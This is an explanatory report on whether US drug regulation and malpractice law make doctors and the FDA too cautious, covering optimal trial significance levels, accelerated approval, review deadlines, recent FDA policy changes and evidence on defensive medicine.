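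The researchers measured the severity of each disease on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using American data from 2010. They added deaths to years lived with disability, then divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The side effects of medical treatment scored 0.07, and the researchers used that figure for every drug. Missing an effective drug for pancreatic cancer was therefore about ten times as bad as approving an ineffective one, while for prostate cancer it was 0.7 times as bad. They also assumed that half of all candidate drugs work.

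| Disease | Severity | Best significance level | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual 2.5% limit on false positives was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too loose for the other five. The 2019 version puts the best limit at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. At 27.9%, more than a quarter of useless pancreatic cancer drugs would be approved, and about 78% of the approved drugs would work. Under the model's assumptions, that risk is worth taking for patients with almost no other hope.

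The prostate cancer result favors a stricter standard than the earlier example, in which a ratio of 0.7 was enough to prefer 10% to 2.5%, because the trial is larger. With 2,414 patients in each group, a trial has 98% power even at the 1.2% level, so a looser standard would let few additional effective drugs through. A regulator that tightened the standard to 1.2% but kept smaller trials would miss many more effective drugs.

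A conventional trial with 90% power to detect an effect of the same size needs 1,345 patients in each group. The best trial under the model was larger than that for 22 of the 25 diseases and smaller only for pancreatic cancer, liver cancer and cirrhosis, so the results do not simply support faster approval.

Some of the model's assumptions favour looser standards. It counts the full severity of the disease as the harm of rejecting an effective drug, as if the drug would have cured everyone, although the assumed effect in the trial is small. It also leaves out what patients and insurers pay for useless drugs, and any loss of trust in the FDA. But the assumption that every ineffective drug has side effects favours stricter standards. The ranking of diseases is more believable than the exact percentages.

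Fear of blame alone also can't explain the results, because an agency that only feared blame would be too strict for every disease, not too loose for diabetes and prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that medicine's usual significance level and power came from other industries, particularly manufacturing. The FDA has faster pathways for serious diseases, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in its published descriptions to show that these use a different statistical threshold. Fear of blame may still explain why the agency has kept a convention that is too strict for most of the deadliest diseases.

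In January 2026 statisticians were discussing draft FDA guidance on Bayesian trials, which formally combine new results with earlier evidence. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) welcomes the agency's treatment of earlier evidence as information rather than subjective belief. But the first design method the guidance proposes calibrates a trial to the probability of approving an ineffective drug, as *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes with some disappointment. That method starts from a limit on wrongful approvals, whereas Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat start from the harm done both by approving ineffective drugs and by rejecting effective ones.

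## What happened when drug review was made faster?

Starting in the late 1980s, the FDA changed how it handled new drugs, first those for AIDS and later almost all others. Some changes let companies sell a drug on earlier and weaker evidence. Others kept the evidence requirements the same but shortened the agency's review. If the old delays had mainly protected officials, patients should have gained from the changes and suffered few additional injuries.

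### AIDS and accelerated approval

In October 1988 about a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland to demand faster access to experimental AIDS drugs. Unlike most victims of slow drug approval, these patients knew they were dying and that the drugs being tested might come too late for them, and they could say so on television.

The FDA approved the first AIDS drug, zidovudine (AZT), in 1987 after a review of less than four months. But proving that a drug extends life can take years of trials, however quickly officials review the results, so in 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval for serious diseases. Companies can start selling a drug once they have shown an effect on a "surrogate endpoint", an early marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. For an AIDS drug the marker might be the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, and for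 a cancer drug it might be whether a tumour shrinks. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial doesn't show this.

A drug can improve a marker without helping the patient. In the Concorde trial, published in 1994, some people with HIV took zidovudine immediately and others waited until they became ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of that group were alive, compared with 94% of those who had waited.

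In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs that the FDA granted between 2013 and 2017. Only 20 (43%) had led to a confirmatory trial showing longer survival or better quality of life. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved. The FDA had converted the other 29 to regular approval, including at least nine that had not shown either benefit.

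That record is poor, but it does not prove that the approvals were a mistake. Even if every unconfirmed drug was ineffective, approving 26 ineffective drugs along with 20 effective ones was worthwhile if missing an effective drug is more than 1.3 times as bad as approving an ineffective one. In the model of Montazerhodjat and Lo described earlier, it was about ten times as bad for pancreatic cancer. Ineffective drugs do more harm the longer they stay on sale, so whether the approvals were worthwhile depends heavily on how quickly companies finish their confirmatory trials.

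### Aduhelm

Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, is the best-known case of too little caution. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. When the company analysed additional data, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the favourable trial could be the main evidence that the drug worked, and ten said no and one was uncertain.

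The FDA granted Aduhelm accelerated approval anyway in June 2021, because the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Three of the advisers resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. Scans had shown brain swelling in about 35% of patients on the high dose, although most of those with swelling had no symptoms. The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to finish a confirmatory trial.

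There was some basis for using amyloid as a marker. In a later trial of lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, patients declined 27% more slowly over 18 months than those on a placebo. But the FDA already had direct evidence of Aduhelm's effect on patients, and it was contradictory. Another trial before approval would have caused some delay but settled whether the drug helped patients. Instead, Medicare restricted coverage, few patients took the drug, and in January 2024 Biogen abandoned both Aduhelm and its confirmatory trial. By then Congress had given the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

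### Fees, reviewers and deadlines

The second reform of 1992 dealt with how long the FDA took to answer a company's application. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency accepts target dates for its decisions. In 1997 Congress shortened the target for a standard review to 10 months and kept the target for priority drugs at six, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA promises to meet these dates for 90% of new drugs, though the law doesn't require it to.

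KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. By 2006, fees supplied $220 million, or 42.5%, of the budget of the FDA's drug centre, according to the National Academies. They found that the additional staff had mostly gone to shortening reviews rather than to the centre's other work, such as detecting the risks of drugs already on sale.

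A shortage of staff can cause long delays without making anyone safer. If an agency receives 60 applications a year and can review 50, the queue grows by ten each year. After five years, a new application waits a year before anyone opens it, and officials then review it with the same care as they would have without the wait. Hiring a fifth more reviewers stops the queue from growing, and a few more will clear it.

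The fee act came close to testing this explanation, because it left the legal standard of proof unchanged. The average review still fell by 14 months, so the standard cannot have required those months. It did still require companies to spend years on trials before they applied, and adding reviewers could not shorten that time.

But the act also changed the officials' incentives. The economist Mary Olson attributes some of the earlier delay to the agency's caution. Target dates make excessive caution easier to see, because anyone can count missed deadlines. Congress must also renew the fees every five years, so an agency that misses its targets puts its budget at risk. In terms of the risk threshold, officials began to bear more of the benefit lost through delay. Because the staff and the deadlines arrived together, one cannot tell from the fall in review times how much each contributed.

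Critics suspected that the deadlines had lowered standards in practice. The consumer group Public Citizen asked for a government investigation into whether this had happened, and wanted the FDA's medical officers protected from pressure by industry, Congress and their own superiors.

### Life-years gained and lost

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals to compare the act's benefits with its harms. It estimated that patients and companies gained between $14 billion and $31 billion from earlier access, which it expressed as the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. It estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 life-years. This "extreme upper bound" assumes that the act was responsible for every drug withdrawn after it began and that those drugs helped nobody.

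The estimate of life-years gained converts $14–31 billion into years of life at $100,000 each, rather than counting people who lived longer. Of that total, $7–11 billion is companies' profit. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the earlier caution had been very expensive, but the patients' share alone, $7–20 billion, comes to between 70,000 and 200,000 life-years.

The estimate of the harm is also less extreme than its name suggests. Philipson and colleagues relied on the FDA's database of suspected side effects, which misses most cases because doctors and patients seldom report them. The database implied that Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, had killed 1,349 people. In 2005 David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and his colleagues compared patients of a large Californian health plan who took Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers. They estimated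 that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 heart attacks nationwide. If 44% were fatal, Vioxx killed at least 38,700 people. Philipson and colleagues assumed 16.2 years of life lost per death, so the loss would be about 627,000 life-years, twice their highest estimate of the gains.

It is uncertain how much of this loss faster review caused, because the FDA might have approved Vioxx under the old system too, only later. If the act put Vioxx on sale a year earlier and Merck would have withdrawn it in 2004 regardless, the extra year accounts for a little under a fifth of the harm, or roughly 120,000 life-years. That would cancel much of the benefit to patients. If a later launch would only have delayed the discovery of the danger, faster review did no additional harm through Vioxx. The whole calculation therefore depends on assumptions about a single drug, because harm from one widely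 used medicine can offset most of the gain from many good decisions made quickly.

### Did faster reviews make drugs less safe?

Olson (2008), in *The risk we bear*, found that, among drugs the FDA approved between 1990 and 2001, those reviewed faster had more reports of serious adverse reactions. This held even after she controlled for how many people used each drug, the condition it treated, how novel it was, and whether it had already been sold abroad. Once she accounted for review speed, the fees companies paid the FDA made little difference, which counts against the theory that companies were buying approvals.

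*Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (Grabowski, 2008) used similar data on drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002. Drugs that were more novel had more serious adverse events, but review time had no clear effect of its own. Novelty complicates any such comparison because the FDA gives priority to drugs for serious diseases with few treatments, and doctors know least about those drugs.

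Findings on the worst outcomes also conflict. Several analyses from 2005, including one by the FDA, found that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety was about the same before and after the act. In the BMJ commentary *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval*, Wolfe (2014) described a newer study which found that withdrawals and "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, had become more common.

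Olson's study counts the people a drug injured but not those it helped, so an increase in adverse reactions would not show whether faster review was worthwhile. Patients could be much better off overall even if injuries rose. In the 1970s, Wardell and Lasagna worried about the same imbalance in record-keeping.

### The rush before the deadline

Deadlines offer a sharper test than a general change in speed. If officials rush approvals to meet a target date, the drugs approved just before that date should have more problems later. Daniel Carpenter, whose account of the FDA's reputation appeared in the previous section, tested this with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, using approval times for all new drugs the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. After the act, approvals bunched up just before the deadlines, and the drugs approved then did worse. In the team's first figures, reported in Insurance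 Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008), these drugs were 5.5 times as likely to be withdrawn and 4.4 times as likely to receive a black-box warning.

The FDA disputed the analysis and pointed out errors in the data. That July, Carpenter acknowledged mistakes but said that the FDA's own records also contained errors and that the conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives a corrected 15% chance that a drug approved near its deadline would later have a severe safety problem. There were 88 such drugs between 1993 and 2005, so 15% is about 13 drugs. Reclassifying a few of them could therefore change the result considerably.

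Later evidence supports the pattern but suggests a different cause. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 drugs and biological products the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, but products reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest. Speed itself is therefore probably not the cause. More likely, reviewers finish easy cases early and still have doubts about the hard ones when the deadline arrives. If so, an agency could keep its short reviews and let reviewers extend the few cases where they still have a specific question.

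### Is there still a drug lag?

Americans no longer get most new medicines later than Europeans do. In a 2012 study, Downing and colleagues found that the United States had been first to approve 121 (64%) of the 190 new drugs approved in both places during the previous decade. For drugs approved between 2011 and 2015, the median review took 306 days at the FDA and 383 at the European Medicines Agency.

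The FDA also approved recent Alzheimer's drugs before the European Union did. It approved lecanemab in January 2023 and donanemab in July 2024. The EU approved them in April and September 2025, after its regulators had hesitated over brain swelling and bleeding. Europe has sometimes approved drugs first. From 2008, European anaesthetists could use sugammadex, which reverses the effect of muscle relaxants after surgery, but the FDA worried about allergic reactions and did not approve it until December 2015.

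Approval dates depend on companies' choices as well as regulators' caution. Firms often apply first in the United States because prices are higher there. Both agencies could also be too cautious, even though the FDA is now faster than its European counterpart. But the FDA has overtaken Europe while still requiring proof that drugs work, so that requirement did not make the lag of Wardell's day unavoidable.

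### Priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced that companies with a "national priority voucher" would get a decision on a drug in one or two months, instead of the usual 10 to 12. According to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, the drugs must still meet the usual standards. Companies submit parts of the application early and talk to reviewers more often, and a panel that includes senior officials discusses the reviewers' recommendation.

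The FDA approved Hernexeos, a lung cancer drug, on 26 February 2026, 44 days after its filing on 13 January. The agency reported that tumours shrank substantially in 76% of previously untreated patients, compared with the 30–45% typical of standard care. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by November the agency had issued 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual.

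Nobody can yet tell whether these reviews missed anything. If one new drug in ten normally develops a severe safety problem, we would expect about one among 12 drugs. If the risk doubled, we would expect about two, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

The choice of drugs is easier to criticise. Faster review does the most good when waiting would harm patients most, but a drug can also qualify because its maker will manufacture it in the United States or lower its price. The first approval under the scheme was meant to strengthen domestic production of an antibiotic. Opponents objected to the "politicization of voucher selection" and to reviews so short that they could endanger patients, in a letter published by the consumer group CSPI (2026). RAPS's *DIA* reports that Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the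 FDA reviewers".

The programme may already be ending. Marty Makary, the commissioner who created it, left in May 2026, and the FDA has issued no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, but the health department denies this. Career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still waiting.

### One trial instead of two

The FDA has traditionally wanted two good trials before it approves a drug. Since 1997 the law has also let it accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", such as results from a related disease or from similar drugs. In February, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that this would become the normal route. The agency followed in June with a draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

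The case for the change depends on how promising the drugs are before they are tested. The table uses the previous section's assumptions that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial and a useful one has an 80% chance. It leaves out confirmatory evidence.

| Drugs that work, of 100 tested | Trials required | Effective drugs approved | Ineffective drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Two | 32 | 0.03 |
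| 50 | One | 40 | 1.25 |
| 5 | Two | 3.2 | 0.06 |
| 5 | One | 4 | 2.4 |

When half the candidates work, dropping the second trial brings patients eight more useful drugs and about one more useless one, and saves the time the second trial would have taken. When only one in twenty works, it adds fewer than one useful drug and more than two useless ones, so confirmatory evidence has to make up for the missing trial. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the FDA would accept a looser statistical threshold where other evidence already favours the drug, but warns that a 2.5% threshold may be too loose where success was unlikely from the start. In the draft, the FDA also prefers trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive to trials that rely on surrogate endpoints.

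The new policy changes less than its announcement suggested. BioPharma Dive points out that more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the market in 2020 had only one main trial behind them. But Arnold & Porter think the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies used to have to justify leaving it out. Under the old default, a reviewer who feared blame could demand more evidence without giving any particular reason.

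Some of the opposition concerned how the agency made the decision. Richard Pazdur, who had spent 26 years at the FDA and briefly led its drug centre, said officials handed him a press release containing a quotation in his name before he resigned and asked him "to just agree to it", according to BioSpace's *‘Just Agree to It’*.

Others thought the policy clashed with the FDA's recent rejections. In April 2026 the agency rejected a cancer drug from Replimune although 34% of patients had responded to it. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the trial had no control group, so the FDA could not separate the drug's effect from that of another medicine the patients were taking. The rejection is consistent with the draft policy, under which the FDA would ask for fewer trials but expect the remaining one to be more convincing.

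### Treatments for very rare diseases

Some genetic diseases affect so few people that no company could run an ordinary trial. In February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism" framework for treatments for these diseases, including gene editing. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the framework's aim as helping to develop individualised therapies. Under the approach Makary and Prasad had outlined, a company would show that it understood the genetic fault, that the treatment had corrected it, and that patients then did better than expected from the known course of the disease.

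Insisting on a randomised trial for these patients in effect denies them treatment permanently, so waiting yields little information. But with a few treated patients, researchers can detect only large benefits and common harms.

Companies also need to know whether a rule will last. Makary first mentioned the pathway on a talk show in April 2025 and described it in a medical journal that November, three months before the draft guidance. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* that Makary's acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, told Congress in July 2026 that neither the journal article nor the document that had introduced the vouchers was FDA policy. Representative Diana DeGette, who had raised the matter, argued that companies plan their studies years ahead and cannot rely on rules announced this way.

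The FDA has also lost many of its reviewers. Medical Economics reports that nearly all of the agency's top career staff left, willingly or not, within a year of President Trump's return to office. By July 2026, the agency was trying to hire thousands of staff. Vouchers and shorter trials do not replace the lost reviewers. A voucher moves one drug to the front of the queue, and if there are too few reviewers, patients waiting for other drugs wait longer.

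## How much medical care is ordered to avoid lawsuits?

A drug regulator who fears blame can refuse an application or wait for more evidence, but a doctor with the same fear is more likely to do something extra, such as order a scan or keep a patient in hospital overnight. Most American doctors in high-risk specialties say they practise this kind of defensive medicine. Studies of medical records have found smaller effects than those reports suggest. In the best-controlled comparison, hospital care cost about 5% less when patients could not sue. Several large changes in the law also barely altered what doctors did.

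### What a lawsuit costs a doctor

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient must prove that the doctor had a duty to provide care, fell short of professional standards, and thereby caused an injury for which a court can award damages. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that patients had sued 31% of American doctors at least once, and that more than 70% of the suits ended without a payment. The 31% includes doctors early in their careers. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error*, a review of doctors' mental health, reports that by age 65, up to 75% of doctors in low-risk specialties and 99% in high-risk ones will have faced a claim.

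Nearly all doctors carry malpractice insurance, so most pay no damages even if they lose. Insurers have traditionally not raised a doctor's premium because of claims against that doctor, and hospitals usually pay the premiums of the doctors who work in them. Carroll, Cutler and Jena (2021) argue in *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* that a claim hurts a doctor mainly through lost time, a damaged reputation and anxiety, which insurance doesn't cover. A claim takes up between 2.7 and 5 days of work on average, and claims against the Florida emergency doctors they studied took more than two years to resolve.

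Fewer than 2% of patients harmed by negligence pursue a claim, while some patients sue doctors who treated them properly. Even careful doctors therefore have reason to worry about any patient who might have a bad outcome.

Suppose a patient comes in with a headache, and a $500 scan would prevent one death for every 100,000 patients like this one. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per death prevented, the scan is worth $142, so the patient should go home without it. But the doctor does not pay the $500 and may be sued if the patient has a brain bleed. In the notation used earlier, going ahead means sending the patient home, the benefit is the money saved, and the doctor's share of that benefit, b, is zero. A doctor who thought only about lawsuits would scan everyone. A doctor who earns a fee for each scan has an even stronger incentive to order it.

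### Extra tests and avoided patients

Researchers call unnecessary tests and treatments "positive" defensive medicine, or assurance behaviour. "Negative" defensive medicine, or avoidance behaviour, means turning away risky patients or giving up procedures that often lead to lawsuits.

Avoidance can do serious harm that never appears in the avoiding doctor's records. *Defensive medicine among neurosurgeons in the Netherlands* reports that at least two patients in Chester County, Pennsylvania, died during the hour-long ambulance journey to the next county. A nearer hospital could not treat them because it had no neurotrauma surgeons, which the article attributes to the local legal climate.

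The two kinds of defensive medicine can push spending in opposite directions. A surgeon who orders more scans raises total spending, while one who stops performing a difficult operation may lower it. A small change in the total can therefore hide larger changes in what doctors do.

### What doctors say they do

The best-known survey took place in Pennsylvania in May 2003, after several large insurers had left the state and premiums had jumped. David Studdert and colleagues questioned more than 800 doctors in six specialties at high risk of lawsuits, including neurosurgery, obstetrics and emergency medicine. According to Fox News' *Doctors Malpractice Fears Hurt Health Care*, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and 92% said they did so by ordering tests, procedures or referrals.

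The survey's 93% is a share of doctors, not of care, so a doctor who orders one defensive scan a month counts the same as one who orders ten a day. The survey also sampled doctors who were afraid of lawsuits, during a period that heightened that fear.

*The Cost of Defensive Medicine on 3 Hospital Medicine Services* came closer to measuring the amount by having hospital doctors rate how defensive their own orders had been on a scale, instead of answering yes or no. They judged 28% of orders, accounting for 13% of costs, at least partly defensive. But only 2.9% of costs came from orders they considered entirely defensive, and most of the defensive spending went on hospital stays that may not have been necessary. The doctors who wrote the most defensive orders spent less than their colleagues, so a doctor's sense of practising defensively was evidently a poor guide to how much that doctor added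 to costs.

Interviews suggest why self-reports are hard to interpret. *Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 interview studies, only one of them American. Many clinicians agreed that defensive practice was everywhere but could name few treatments they had chosen defensively. Their most common example was excessive record-keeping. When they described tests that were unlikely to help, they mentioned fear of missing something more often than fear of being sued, and few had a lawsuit of their own in mind.

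A doctor who orders a scan for fear of missing a tumour, and thinks it is best for the patient, is not practising defensive medicine. But even the doctor finds it hard to separate this motive from fear of a lawsuit. In one obstetric case in the review, a doctor had to choose between inducing labour and performing a caesarean section because the baby might have been ill. The doctor may have been thinking partly about lawsuits, but there were reasonable medical grounds for either choice.

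Fear of lawsuits does seem to predict how doctors behave to some extent. In a study described by Insurance Journal (2013), Emily Carrier and colleagues matched doctors' stated worry about malpractice with their patients' insurance claims. Doctors who worried more ordered more tests for new complaints such as headaches and back pain. But testing was not consistently related to how strict malpractice law was in a doctor's state. Worried doctors may be more anxious people who would order more tests under any law.

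### Heart patients and the national bill

States have changed their malpractice laws many times, usually when premiums were rising. The most prominent reform is a cap on "noneconomic" damages, which compensate for pain and suffering. These changes gave economists a series of natural experiments.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, examined nearly all elderly patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, who were in hospital with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. They compared changes in hospital spending over the year after a patient fell ill in states that had reformed malpractice law and states that had not. Reforms that directly reduced liability, such as caps on damages, lowered spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. In a later paper they revised the range to 4% to 7%.

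The most widely cited national estimate is based on these heart patients. In 2010 Michelle Mello, Amitabh Chandra, Atul Gawande and David Studdert put the cost of the whole malpractice system at $55.6 billion a year, or 2.4% of American health spending, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Medical liability costs in U.S. pegged at 2.4 percent of annual health* (2010). Payments to patients came to $5.7 billion, and administration and other expenses to just over $4 billion. They attributed the other $45.6 billion, or about 2% of health spending, to defensive medicine. Some supporters of reform had put the cost of the liability system as high as 10%.

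The largest item in the estimate has the weakest evidence. Mello and her colleagues calculated it by extending Kessler and McClellan's result from heart patients to other kinds of care, and they rated the quality of their evidence as "low". In a passage quoted by the health-care blogger Paduda (2010), they explained that doctors in other fields may have less freedom to vary treatment, which would make the figure too high. If the true effect were half as large, the estimate for defensive medicine would fall to about $23 billion.

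Other estimates are similar. *Defensive Medicine* (Katz, 2019) puts the cost at about 2.8% of health spending. Thomas, Ziller and Thayer examined 35 specialties and found that defensive medicine costs little and that tort reform would save little (*Low Costs Of Defensive Medicine, Small Savings From Tort Reform*).

Later research has weakened the result for heart patients. In the Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman reexamined the caps of the 1980s. Using control variables similar to Kessler and McClellan's, they also found that Medicare spending fell. But in their 2017 study, they found no evidence that spending fell or rose after those caps.

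*Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black, 2019) studied a newer wave of caps from the 2000s. It followed individual Medicare patients in states that adopted caps and states that did not, focusing on the services most likely to be defensive. Surprisingly, doctors ordered more of the main imaging tests after a cap, and Medicare spent more on laboratory work and radiology. Rates of heart procedures such as stents and bypass surgery did not rise and probably fell.

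The extra imaging contradicts the usual account of defensive medicine, which predicts less of it. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, Moghtaderi and colleagues suggest that doctors who feel safer may tolerate more uncertainty about treatment, which could lead to cheaper or more expensive choices. That might explain fewer heart operations, but it explains the additional scans less well, since a doctor who tolerates uncertainty should need fewer of them.

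### Patients who cannot sue

A cap only reduces what a patient can win, but Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied a group of American patients who could not sue at all. Their study, described in NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), used records from the Military Health System, which covers military personnel and their families. Federal law bars active-duty personnel from suing over treatment by military doctors in a base hospital. Their spouses and children can sue over treatment there, and everyone can sue over treatment in a civilian hospital.

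Military and civilian hospitals differ in other ways, so Frakes and Gruber used family members and retirees, who can sue in both places, as a control group. They subtracted any difference in care that also appeared among these patients and attributed only the rest to immunity.

The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. The researchers found that immunity reduced inpatient care by about 5% and diagnostic testing by 22%. When the military closed hospitals on some bases, active-duty patients moved to civilian hospitals, where they could sue. The researchers' estimate from these closures was again about 5%.

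This is the strongest evidence that defensive medicine exists, because the patients' right to sue varied within the same hospitals. The researchers caution that military doctors are more likely to receive a salary than other American doctors, and that active-duty patients are unusually healthy. Doctors on a base also treated patients who could sue, and if they carried the same habits over to patients who could not, the true effect of lawsuits would be larger than 5%. *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, an interview about the study, describes the impact on national spending as limited, since costs fell by only 5% even when patients lost the right to sue altogether.

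### Emergency doctors with near immunity

Three states came close to giving civilian doctors the same protection. Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, changed the standard for emergency care from ordinary negligence to gross negligence. To win, a patient had to show more than carelessness, something closer to a conscious disregard of serious danger. Lawyers in those states said the new standard provided "virtual immunity", according to The Hospitalist.

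Emergency departments seemed an ideal place to look for a response, because doctors there know little about their patients and have scanners close at hand. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared Medicare patients' visits in the three states with those in neighbouring states, before and after the reforms. Doctors did not order fewer CT or MRI scans or admit fewer patients to hospital in any of the three. Charges per visit fell by 3.6% in Georgia, but not detectably in Texas or South Carolina.

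Carroll, Cutler and Jena studied how emergency doctors in Florida responded to a patient's claim against them, rather than to a change in the law, and found a clear response. Claims arrived an average of five quarters after the injury and often came as a surprise, so the researchers could compare accused doctors with similar colleagues who faced no claim.

After a claim, accused doctors treated 9% fewer patients than their colleagues and spent 5% more on each one, ordering more laboratory tests and scans. Their total spending therefore fell by between 4% and 5% (0.91 × 1.05 = 0.956). Looking only at this total would wrongly suggest that lawsuits made doctors more economical in treating patients.

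Doctors accused over the care of a pregnant patient spent more on every kind of patient afterwards, and doctors reacted just as strongly when the patient dropped the claim as when the insurer paid. They therefore do not appear to be learning from a mistake. But the researchers could not judge the value of all the additional care, and they describe their results as consistent with defensive medicine rather than proof of it. They estimate that all such claims together raise spending in Florida's emergency departments by about 1%. The increase is small because only 3% of the doctors are accused in a given year and other doctors see the patients whom the accused doctors no longer treat.

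*Fear and Defensive Medicine* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025) found a similar response in a Chinese city. After a lawsuit, doctors turned away high-risk patients, performed fewer operations and ordered more tests, and patients did no better. The reaction spread to departments not named in the suit and faded within ten weeks. Doctors reacted about equally whether their hospital won or lost. They reacted far more strongly after a violent attack on a colleague, which suggests that they were responding to fear rather than money.

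| Study | What changed | Whose care | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler and McClellan | State reforms that directly reduced liability | Elderly heart patients | Hospital spending fell 5–9% |
| Moghtaderi and colleagues | Damage caps in the 2000s | Medicare patients | More imaging; probably fewer heart procedures |
| Frakes and Gruber | Patients could not sue | Military inpatients | 5% less care; 22% less testing |
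| Waxman and colleagues | Gross negligence standard | Emergency patients in three states | No fall in scans or admissions; lower charges in one state |
| Carroll and colleagues | A claim against the doctor | Florida emergency patients | 9% fewer patients; 5% more spent on each |

### Why changing the law often changed so little

Most malpractice reforms reduced costs for insurers rather than doctors. Carroll and colleagues report that damage caps lower payouts by 20% to 30%, but the insurer keeps that saving. The evidence that caps reduce the number of claims is weaker. Florida already limited noneconomic damages against emergency practitioners to $150,000 per claimant when Carroll and colleagues studied it, but the doctors there still changed their behaviour after a claim.

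That argument works less well for the gross negligence standard, which should have discouraged lawyers from bringing cases at all. But doctors have to notice a change in the law, and believe in it, before they act on it. Katz reports that doctors overestimate their own risk of being sued, and that their perceptions rarely match how strict their state's law is. The Congressional Budget Office found no drop in claims until three years after a reform. Doctors whose colleagues were sued under the old law may stay afraid for longer than that.

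Defensive habits can also become standard practice. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of American neurosurgeons, found that 72% ordered scans solely to protect themselves. In the article's example, doctors once relied on a careful history and examination to decide which patients with back pain needed an MRI, but now these patients often get one in case they need surgery. Courts judge doctors by professional standards, so once most doctors order the scan, a doctor who doesn't takes a legal risk. The process resembles the regulatory ratchet that critics see in nuclear safety, except that no regulator has to add the requirement.

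Doctors have reasons besides avoiding lawsuits to order more care. They may be paid for each service, patients may ask for a scan, and finding a rare disease early is satisfying. Moghtaderi and colleagues argue that removing the legal risk may not change much because the other reasons to "do more" remain.

None of this discredits the military result, in which testing fell sharply. The results may differ because the military immunity was more complete and settled. Active-duty patients had been unable to sue for decades, so doctors on a base had no recent change to learn about and little reason to doubt that the protection would hold.

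### Do patients gain from the extra care?

If the extra care protected patients, their outcomes should have worsened when doctors provided less of it. Most studies have found no such effect. Kessler and McClellan found no substantial change in deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence of worse outcomes in the military, though they did not consider their results conclusive. Moghtaderi and colleagues found no evidence that damage caps affected mortality.

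These studies can rule out a large benefit from defensive care, but they cannot show that it is worth less than it costs, because even a tiny benefit could justify the cost. Suppose a hospital stay costs $10,000, of which $500 is defensive care. At a value of $14.2 million per death prevented, that care would be worthwhile if it saved one patient in 28,400. If 0.5% of patients normally die, researchers would need about 60 million stays in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

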